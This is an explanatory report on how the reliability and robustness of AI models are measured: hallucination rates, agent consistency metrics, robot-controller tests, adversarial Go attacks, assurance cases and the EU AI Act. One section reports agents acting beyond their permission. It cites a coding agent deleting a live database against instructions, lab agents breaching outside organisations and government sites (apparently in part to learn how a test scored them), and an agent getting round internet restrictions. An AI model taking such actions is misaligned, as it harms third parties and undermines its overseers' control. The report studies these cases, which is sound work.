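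The mathematics is convincing for facts that follow no pattern. The claim about scoring is plausible but harder to establish. Tests do reward guessing, but measuring how much of it they cause would require training similar models under both kinds of scoring. Penalties can't help when a model is confident and wrong, because it will answer anyway. Some errors also have other causes. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through a problem before answering, counted correctly. Three of the four researchers on the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in treating hallucination as an industry-wide problem, although anyone can check how the tests award points.

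### How often recent models make things up

A language model's error rate depends on the questions it is asked. The questions in SimpleQA are obscure, and a more practical test is whether a model invents software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install from public collections. A criminal can publish harmful software under an invented name and wait for someone to follow the model's advice and install it.

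*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models mention packages that do not exist, using almost 40,000 responses from each. The share of mentioned packages that did not exist ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). The best model in a similar test of 2024 models, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best result had not improved in two years. None of the five was among the strongest models on sale by autumn 2026, and the newest ones may do better.

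The ranking also depends on what the tester counts. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned, but the lowest share of responses containing an invented name, at 2.15%. It refused 31.51% of the requests, and a refusal cannot contain an invented name. A programmer who needs an answer might prefer a model that refuses less often.

Rewording a question can greatly change the error rate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six older, freely available models on terms and entities that don't exist. The models gave false answers 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So a model may describe something in detail even if it would deny that the thing exists when asked directly. Rates also varied by model, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Some of the low rates reflect a general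 reluctance to answer, since models that declined to describe invented concepts also tended to decline more often when the concept was real.

### How reliable agents are

An AI agent may act on its own mistake before a person can check it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They argue that the usual measure, the average share of tasks completed, leaves out most of what a user needs to know. An agent that fails on the same 10% of tasks every time is easier to work with than one that fails on a random 10%, and a badly formatted reply is much less serious than a deleted file.

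They derived twelve metrics, in four groups, from how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge reliability. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Whether attempts use the same kinds of action equally often |
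| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether attempts take the actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the time and cost vary between attempts |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of normal accuracy kept when tools break down |
| Robustness | Environment | Share of normal accuracy kept when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Wording | Share of normal accuracy kept when instructions are in other words |
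| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

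Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Two agents that are both 50% accurate can therefore score very differently. One that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, because p is 1 or 0 for every task, while one that solves each task on half of its attempts scores 0, because p is always 0.5. Even an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task scores only 0.64. An agent that never solves anything scores a perfect 1, so the metric means little without the agent's accuracy.

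#### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

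Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice, so most of the remaining variation came from causes such as rounding and the load on the provider's computers. They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with faults injected at a rate of 20%, and with altered formats and names. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used another language model to check for broken rules.

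Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but take them in a different order.

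Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions still caused many of them to fail. For example, an agent may complete one of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" but fail the other, even though a person would understand both as the same request. Newer models did modestly better with reworded instructions.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help users find the failures. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on tasks the agent completes than on tasks it fails. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

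Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

#### How far to trust these results

The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and this choice may explain some of the slow progress. Most models were close to the maximum at handling faults and changed formats, so those two metrics had little room to rise. The low outcome consistency is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the metrics are weighted.

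With five attempts per task, even that number is somewhat imprecise. An agent that truly succeeds half the time cannot score exactly 50% in five attempts, and by chance it will sometimes succeed or fail in all five. Its expected consistency is 0.2 instead of 0, so measured scores slightly overstate the consistency of erratic agents.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two collections of tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and that they ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Faulty tests can also distort the results. When they put back the 24 flawed τ-bench tasks, nearly all agents looked less predictable, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

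Unreliability matters more when nobody checks the work. Programmers use coding assistants that make many mistakes, because they can review the code before using it. When an agent issues refunds by itself, nobody is there to catch its mistakes, which can also accumulate over a long task.

### How errors compound over long tasks

Suppose an agent has the same chance s of getting each step of a task right, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is then sⁿ.

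| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will fail most tasks of 100 steps. To complete 90% of them, it must be right about 99.9% of the time at each step, which means making a tenth as many errors.

A simulated robot experiment closely matches this arithmetic. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot-control model called ABot-M0 on 1,000 sequences of five tasks, ending each sequence at the first failure. The model completed 3,625 of the 4,054 tasks it attempted, or 89.4%. At that rate, it would complete five independent tasks in a row 57.2% of the time. It completed all five in 57.1% of sequences.

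The formula fit so well partly because the rules didn't allow retries. Agents that work on a computer can often notice a failed step and try again, so they may do much better than the formula predicts. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, read the error message and correct the line before the error makes the task fail.

Errors also share causes, which the independence assumption leaves out. Two agents might both get 90% of steps right in ten-step tasks, and the formula would then predict that each completes 35% of tasks. This is correct for an agent that makes its errors at random. But another agent might get every step right in nine tasks out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth, because it has misread the instructions, so it completes 90%. The formula can also overestimate the completion rate, since an early error can make later ones more likely when the agent keeps working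 from its own wrong result.

Only tests on whole tasks can show which of these effects is larger, but the formula is still a useful warning against judging an agent by short demonstrations.

### What laboratories' own agents did without permission

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents took unauthorised actions. The largest took place in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

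At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Two more cases, both at OpenAI, became public in September. An agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

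Like the incident databases, these cases can't show how often such actions happen. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a rate in simulation, which The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The count includes only completed attacks, so the difference may partly reflect greater hacking skill rather than less restraint. Either way, the fall in rule-breaking that Rabanser's team found in customer service evidently doesn't extend to every kind of work.

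### Robot controllers

Robot-control models, which are related to language models, take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and produce the movements of a robot arm. Researchers call them vision-language-action models, and many test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The best models now succeed at these tasks almost every time.

For LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues altered these tasks in seven ways: they moved the camera, changed the arm's starting position, reworded the instruction, varied the lighting, replaced the textures of tables and backgrounds, added noise to the images, and rearranged the objects. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered tasks. Models that had succeeded about 95% of the time fell below 30% under modest changes. The table gives success rates for two models from that study, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, and three from 2026. None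 had trained on the altered tasks.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ZimaBlue | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% | – | 98.2% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting position | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% | 88.9% | 96.2% |
| Wording of instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 86.8% |
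| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 90.2% | 93.1% | 96.4% |
| Layout of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 86.1% | 58.4% |

Changes in camera position and starting position caused the most failures in 2025. A model that has learned to link certain pictures to certain movements will reach for the wrong place when the whole picture shifts. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist helped, because it moves with the hand and sees the object up close. With the main camera blacked out and only the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded in between 43% and 67% of tasks.

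#### Models that ignored their instructions

Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm, apparently because the models made little use of them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed in the group of LIBERO tasks that involve picking out an object. They then asked models for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero because the models tended to keep fetching the original object.

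This is another case of shortcut learning. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, a model can do the task from the picture alone, without using the instruction. Something similar happened with the position of objects. Several models ignored distracting items added to a scene but failed when the target was somewhere new.

#### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. The highest overall score reported without training on the altered tasks is 87.8%, in *ΔWAM* (2026), but its success rates for the seven kinds of change average 83.4%, or about 82.8% when weighted by the number of tasks of each kind. The next highest score, 86.7% in *ZimaBlue* (2026), matches the average of its seven rates, so it is safer to rely on.

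Both models still fail about 40% of the time when the camera has moved. *ZimaBlue* reports the opposite pattern for a rival, InternVLA-A1.5, which succeeded in 83.1% of tasks with a moved camera but only 55.1% with a new starting position. The overall scores of these two models differ by less than a point, so a buyer who compared only those scores would miss this difference.

High scores on the original LIBERO are a poor guide to which model will keep succeeding when test conditions change. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% on LIBERO and 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus, while Ma and colleagues measured a fall from 96.75% to 80.03% for ABot-M0. The success rate also depends on the size of the change. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), it was 80.4% at the mildest of five difficulty levels and 53.3% at the most severe.

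Training on a particular change, such as a moved camera, is an effective way to reduce the failures it causes. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), the success rate with moved cameras rose from 16.8% to 87.2% after the model trained on the same scenes from several viewpoints, with no loss on the standard tasks. ZimaBlue's success rate with moved cameras rose from 58.1% to 95.4% after it trained on LIBERO-Plus's training set, and its overall score reached 92.0%, but its success rate with new starting positions fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. These gains show only that models can learn to handle changes their developers foresaw.

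*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports results on LIBERO-Pro, another altered version of LIBERO. LIBERO-Pro's changes include asking for a different task in the same scene. π0.5, a successor to π0, scores about 85% overall on LIBERO-Plus, but its success rate on LIBERO-Pro ranged from 0.75% to 96.0% across the four kinds of change.

According to *Flex-π* (2026), LIBERO-Plus also has a fault in its released code, which added details of the alteration, such as a label for the camera position, to instructions that should have stayed the same. Models tested with that code faced two changes at once, so some of the performance drop blamed on the camera may have come from the altered instructions. The effect was probably small for 2025 models if they largely ignored their instructions, but it could be larger for newer models that follow them.

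All of these tests took place in simulation. *ZimaBlue* also tested a real robot arm on eight household tasks, and repeated four of them with flashing lights, unfamiliar tablecloths or distracting objects. On those four, the robot succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts (87.5%) under standard conditions and 23 of 40 (57.5%) under altered ones. With only 40 attempts in each condition, the exact size of the fall is uncertain. More varied training again made a large difference. Doubling the amount of video of people at work, from 60,000 to 120,000 hours, raised success under altered conditions from 35.0% to 57.5%, but added only 5 percentage points under standard ones.

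### Superhuman Go programs that lose to strange moves

Go programs can fail even though they play a game with fixed rules and have been far stronger than any person for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

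The opponent didn't play Go well, but it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save the ring. The trick also worked against other leading programs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo program without computer help. KataGo had become superhuman mainly by playing against itself, and programs that play sensibly seldom produce such positions.

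KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined that repair and two others. For one, the researchers trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it, over several rounds. For the other, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. The repairs gave some protection against known attacks, but new attackers trained against each repaired program won 91% of games against KataGo with the added positions, 81% after the repeated rounds, and 78% against the new network. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

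An ordinary opponent would almost never stumble on these moves, so the results describe the worst case and are little help in estimating how often KataGo loses in normal play. Such results matter when someone has a reason to look for a model's weaknesses and can practise against it, as forgers do with deepfake detectors.

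## What criteria does the computing literature propose, and do they set a pass mark?

Engineers and researchers have drawn up several lists of what a developer should check before releasing a model. The lists overlap a good deal, but none of them sets a minimum accuracy or maximum error rate for all models, and neither does the EU's AI Act.

Most of the proposed criteria appear in three catalogues. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) sets out tests for teams that run machine learning in live products. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys ways to show that a model is safe enough for uses such as driverless cars. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for explicit robustness claims and compile requirements for audits, in which an auditor judges whether the evidence supports such a claim.

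| | Breck and colleagues | Ashmore and colleagues | Owotogbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Intended users | Product teams | Developers of safety-critical systems | Designers of robustness audits |
| Contents | 28 tests in 4 groups | 14 properties across 4 stages of development | 44 requirements in 16 categories |
| Basis | Experience at Google and interviews with 36 teams | Two decades of published research | 74 studies and a survey of 128 people |
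| Overall score | 0 to 7 | None | None |
| Pass mark for a model | None, only example thresholds | None | None; thresholds should suit the field of use |

### The ML Test Score

Breck's team worked at Google on systems such as those that predict which advertisements people will click. Their 28 tests fall into four groups of seven.

The data tests check training data for errors, much as programmers check code for bugs. In one test, a team writes rules for the data, such as that an adult's height must be between one and ten feet, so that software can flag any record that breaks them. The model tests include checking that a much simpler model wouldn't do just as well. They also include checking that the model is accurate enough in every important group of cases, because overall accuracy can rise by 1% even as accuracy for one country falls by 50%.

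The infrastructure tests cover the software around the model, including whether the team can try a new version on a small share of users first and quickly return to the old version if something goes wrong. The monitoring tests check for problems in the live system. Breck and colleagues think the most important of these may be the test that compares the model's inputs in training and in use. Teams often write one program to prepare the training data and a faster one to prepare live data. If the two programs produce different results from the same data, the developers' own code causes a distribution shift.

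A team earns half a point for carrying out a test by hand and circulating the results, or a full point if software runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each group is therefore worth up to 7 points. The final score is the lowest of the four group scores. Suppose the company with the sign classifier has done the following:

| Group | Automated tests | Manual tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
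| Data | 4 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Model | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Infrastructure | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The company's final score is 1.5, which Breck and colleagues interpret as a first attempt that may need more investment. The four groups average about 4.1, and a final score that high would have counted as "appropriate for mission-critical systems", their label for scores above 3 and up to 5. Automating another data test would not change the final score, but adding one automated monitoring test would raise it to 2.5, or "reasonably tested".

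They chose the minimum because they consider all four groups important, and an average would let a team make up for neglecting one by doing more in another. They acknowledge the drawback that an engineer who improves an already strong group won't raise the score.

The interviews with 36 Google teams suggest that even experienced engineers skip many of these checks. No test was used by more than 80% of the teams. Comparing training inputs with live ones was among the rarest tests, although mismatches had caused problems across many products. The questions also exposed gaps that teams hadn't noticed. One team working on speech was confident that its system couldn't be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers". The team agreed, when asked, that it had not considered whether the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

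The ML Test Score measures how thoroughly a team tests its model, not how well the model performs. A team can earn a full point for automatically checking accuracy in every country, whatever level of accuracy it requires. Breck and colleagues give an example of a release rule, in which the error rate for a group of cases must be below 5% and must differ by less than 1% from the previous version's, but they don't argue for these figures.

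Their evidence for the score bands is also fairly weak. They report that the bands matched people's impressions of a number of Google systems, but not that high-scoring systems failed less often. The tests also suit some models better than others. Teams that used only images or audio felt many of the data tests didn't apply to them, and teams for whom correct labels were expensive had trouble measuring quality at all. Developers of language models would probably have both complaints.

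### Requirements for each stage of development

Ashmore and colleagues want evidence strong enough for systems whose errors can injure someone. They divide a model's development into four stages and list the properties each stage should have.

| Stage | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Relevant | The data match the intended setting, so German road signs won't do for British roads |
| Data | Complete | The data cover the conditions, and combinations of conditions, that the model may meet |
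| Data | Balanced | No class or feature is badly under-represented |
| Data | Accurate | The measurements and labels are right |
| Training | Performant | The model does well on measures that suit its use |
| Training | Robust | The model does well on inputs unlike its training data |
| Training | Reusable | Other systems can use the model or parts of it |
| Training | Interpretable | People can analyse why the model gave an output |
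| Verification | Comprehensive | The checks cover every requirement and operating condition |
| Verification | Contextually relevant | The checks concern things that matter in use, such as weather instead of image contrast |
| Verification | Comprehensible | The people who rely on the results can understand them |
| Deployment | Fit for purpose | The model suits the particular system it is part of |
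| Deployment | Tolerated | The system can cope when the model is occasionally wrong |
| Deployment | Adaptable | Developers can update the model easily and safely |

Completeness is especially hard to judge. The number of possible greyscale pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 157,000 digits. Nearly all of these pictures would look like static, so a tester has to decide which inputs matter. Ashmore and colleagues identify three sets. The operational domain contains inputs that testers should expect in normal use, including a picture taken with a fly on the lens. The failure domain contains inputs the model may receive when another part of the system breaks, such as a picture taken through a cracked lens. The adversarial domain contains inputs that an attacker has prepared, such as the stop sign with graffiti. Testing a sign classifier only on ordinary street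 photographs covers part of the operational domain and none of the other two.

Testers of ordinary software often set a target for coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. This doesn't work for a neural network, the kind of model behind most image classifiers, because it does much the same arithmetic for every input. A few photographs could run almost all of the code but reveal very little about how the model treats others. Researchers have proposed substitutes that account for the model's internal structure. Ashmore and colleagues object that nobody had shown what a tester gains by reaching a particular level of coverage, so nobody could say what level to require. They also doubt that one level would suit every application.

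That was the position in 2019, and their survey lists 35 open problems. The properties are still useful for finding out what a developer has forgotten. For example, the COVID-19 models that learned ordinary pneumonia from children's X-rays failed on relevance. But listing "complete" and "balanced" doesn't make them measurable, and two reasonable engineers could disagree about whether a set of photographs has either property.

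### Requirements for robustness audits

Owotogbe and colleagues propose 44 requirements in the newest and longest catalogue. Of these, 16 concern people and organisation, 23 concern the work of the audit, and 5 concern qualities such as affordability. Under these requirements, an auditor should record which kinds of change the audit covers, justify what it leaves out, look for shortcut learning where relevant, and repeat the assessment when the data, users or model change.

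To compile the list, the researchers searched for studies published between January 2019 and February 2026. They found 2,890 records and kept 74, from which they derived 43 requirements. They then asked people with experience in AI or robustness testing to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. The 128 usable replies gave 5,504 ratings, of which 81.2% were a 4 or a 5. The researchers considered a requirement strongly supported if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed with it. This was true of 41 of the 43 requirements.

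The last requirement is that auditors should state how limited access to outside components, such as a language model bought from another company, restricts their conclusions. The researchers added it after the survey, in response to comments from two respondents, so nobody has rated it.

The search left gaps in the catalogue. To limit irrelevant results, the researchers required each record to contain a word such as "practitioner" or "engineer" and also "interview" or "survey". A technical paper on measuring robustness could easily contain none of these, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work.

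There are also two reasons to give the high level of agreement less weight. The researchers invited 1,720 people, found largely by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "AI robustness", and 143 replied. People who work on robustness and take the time to answer a survey about it are likely to favour more of it. Respondents could also endorse every requirement, since they didn't have to rank them or say what they would give up to meet them. The survey therefore gives little help to an auditor with limited time and money, who would need to know which requirements matter most.

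Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits. People in the field who were surveyed found them sensible, but a bad model could still pass an audit that meets all 44.

### Assurance cases

After working through a catalogue, a developer still has to decide whether the results are enough. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects the evidence to a claim about the system, such as "the train is safe". *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers use such arguments for systems whose failures must be rare, and what changes when a system contains AI.

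*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the parts of a case in the version that Bloomfield and Rushby developed. For a car that reads speed limits with the sign classifier, they might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car misjudges the speed limit no more than once in a million signs.
- **Sub-claims:** the classifier seldom misreads a sign, and the car notices most misreadings by comparing them with a map.
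- **Evidence:** results from tests of the classifier and of the comparison with the map.
- **Argument:** the reasoning that leads from the evidence and sub-claims to the main claim.
- **Side claim:** the test photographs are typical of the roads where people will drive the car.
- **Defeater:** a doubt about any of these, for example that none of the photographs show snow.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in which the car misjudged ten limits in a day. An undercutting defeater, such as the missing snow, casts doubt on the claim without showing that it is false. The developer has to answer each doubt, change the system to deal with it, or openly accept the remaining risk.

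#### How much trust to place in the model

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can make a strong enough case for an AI model by itself. They argue that testing alone cannot justify confidence when the risks go beyond the everyday. For conventional systems, engineers supplement testing with a detailed understanding of how the design works, but large trained models are too opaque for anyone to understand them this way.

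Their solution is to rely on the model as little as possible and rest the case mainly on simpler components that guard it. In the example, the guard is the comparison with the map. If it catches 99 of every 100 misreadings, a classifier that misreads one sign in 10,000 is good enough for the one-in-a-million claim. Ashmore and colleagues similarly say that a system should tolerate its model's errors by detecting a wrong output and replacing it with a safe value.

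But a guard often needs AI too. A guard that stops a driverless car from hitting other vehicles has to detect them, which is the same task that needed a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and suggest using several different guards, with simpler ones checking the more complex. They also recognise the rival approach of building trust in the model itself through careful training and testing, and expect most real systems to combine the two. The guards' usefulness depends on how independent they are. If the maps are out of date at roadworks and the classifier also goes wrong there, the map check will miss far more than one misreading in 100 at those sites.

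#### The objection from confirmation bias

People building a case for a system tend to find support for it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this confirmation bias "a natural concern with assurance cases" in their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They write that outside reviewers help but usually get involved only occasionally, mostly near the end, when the argument is largely complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby say developers should search systematically for defeaters, or doubts about the assurance case, from the beginning. They should record how they dealt with each one, as safety engineers already do with hazards. Developers should also consider counterclaims, and may build a countercase, a full assurance case for the opposite conclusion. Someone who has to argue that a car is unsafe is more likely to ask about snow. Bloomfield and Rushby also want to avoid excessive caution, which can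 lead developers to collect unnecessary evidence or reject a good system.

This advice is sensible, but it only partly solves the problem. The people looking for defeaters usually work for the company that wants to sell the product, and they decide when they have looked hard enough. A countercase written by a rival team, or by someone paid for each serious flaw they find, would be more convincing.

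#### How much evidence is enough

Bloomfield and Rushby propose using probability to judge how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. One such measure, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

log [P(C given E) / P(C)]

where P(C) is the probability someone gives the claim before seeing the evidence E, and P(C given E) is the probability afterwards. An engineer who moves from 50% to 90% after a successful test gets log 1.8, or about 0.26 using base-10 logarithms.

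*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the risk that criminals will use an AI model for cyber attacks. One claim in its example is that monitoring detects every new attack within a day. The paper notes that Bloomfield and Rushby don't say what value of the measure would be enough, presumably because this depends on the use and how dangerous a failure would be.

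A universal threshold for this measure would have another problem, because the result depends on what the person believed beforehand. Evidence that raises one engineer's confidence from 50% to 90% should raise a colleague's from 80% to about 97%. The colleague gets a value of only 0.08 or 0.09, even though both saw the same test and the colleague ends up more confident than the engineer. The measure can help people compare pieces of evidence and spot weak ones, but it would make a poor pass mark.

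### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will also impose legal requirements on companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU. It calls a system high-risk if its use could seriously affect people's safety or rights, as in recruitment, education and biometric identification. Articles 9 to 14 require the provider to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document it, keep records, inform the organisations that use it and allow for human oversight. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

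Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article doesn't define an appropriate level, but a provider that falls short could be fined. Owotogbe and colleagues note that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

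Researchers and companies have started to fill in the detail themselves. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for developers of hiring software. They found that a company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model may not be able to get the technical information it needs to show that the finished system complies, even though it is responsible for that system. A clearer standard wouldn't remove this difficulty.

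The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards fell behind schedule, which is one reason the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025.

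International standards exist, but they serve a different purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, so certification does not prove that a particular model is accurate. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use mathematical methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

American guidance also lets developers set the pass mark. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. It advises companies that make large models to set their own limits for unacceptable risk and check their models against them before deciding whether to go ahead. A company can therefore choose limits that its model will meet.

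### Should there be fixed thresholds?

The main arguments for fixed thresholds are that they make results comparable and rules enforceable. If one company reports accuracy in fog and another reports accuracy with random noise, a buyer can't tell which model is better. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want auditors to use the same measures, and the same rules for what is acceptable, when they assess similar claims. A regulator can also check whether a company has reached a required score of 95%, whereas lawyers can argue at length over what was "appropriate".

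The main argument against common thresholds is that the right level depends on the use. The sign classifier may be good enough for drafting a map but not for controlling a car's speed. The same catalogue that calls for common rules also recommends thresholds suited to the risks of each field. Ashmore and colleagues point out that a model can be fit for purpose in one system but not in another.

A threshold can also mislead when the test behind it is poor. The free model that called every political image fake would have passed a rule requiring 85% accuracy. Scores changed when the ImageNet test was rebuilt with new photographs, so a law requiring a certain score would also have to specify the photographs. Developers who know the test can also train for it, as some did with the altered robot tasks.

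These objections are strong against a single pass mark for all AI, but much weaker against a pass mark for one use. Two products that read breast scans could face the same test, on scans neither company has seen, and have to find the same share of cancers without exceeding a set rate of false alarms. If "similar claims" means claims about the same use, the two requirements from Owotogbe's team are compatible. Somebody would have to pay for the scans, keep them secret and replace them as equipment changes.

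When nobody knows what level of performance to demand, a regulator can require a model to do at least as well as whatever it replaces. The Swedish breast-screening trial made this kind of comparison. The standard is easy to defend if current practice is good, but a poor model could pass if current practice is even worse.

General-purpose language models are the hardest to set a pass mark for, because people use them for thousands of tasks and a separate threshold for each is impractical. Their developers could at least publish their acceptance criteria before testing, so that they can't quietly lower the standard after a disappointing result. The standard might still be too low, but outsiders could see it and object before release.

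## How is robustness to changed inputs tested?

Testers measure a model's robustness by changing its inputs in a controlled way and checking how often its outputs remain acceptable. Some tests imitate natural conditions, such as fog or a shaky camera. Others search for the most harmful change an attacker could make within a set limit. Image classifiers now handle many natural changes well, but the top model on the main public ranking of attack resistance still fails on about a quarter of the test images.

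### The steps of a test

The sign classifier's noise test, which it failed with 88% accuracy against a required 90%, involved five steps:

1. Choose the changes. The tester picked Gaussian noise because the company's cameras produce grainy pictures in poor light.
2. Choose their severity. The tester measured the grain in some real night-time pictures and set σ at 0.1.
3. Run the model on the original and the altered photographs.
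4. Compute a score, in this case the accuracy on the noisy copies.
5. Compare the score with the acceptance criterion.

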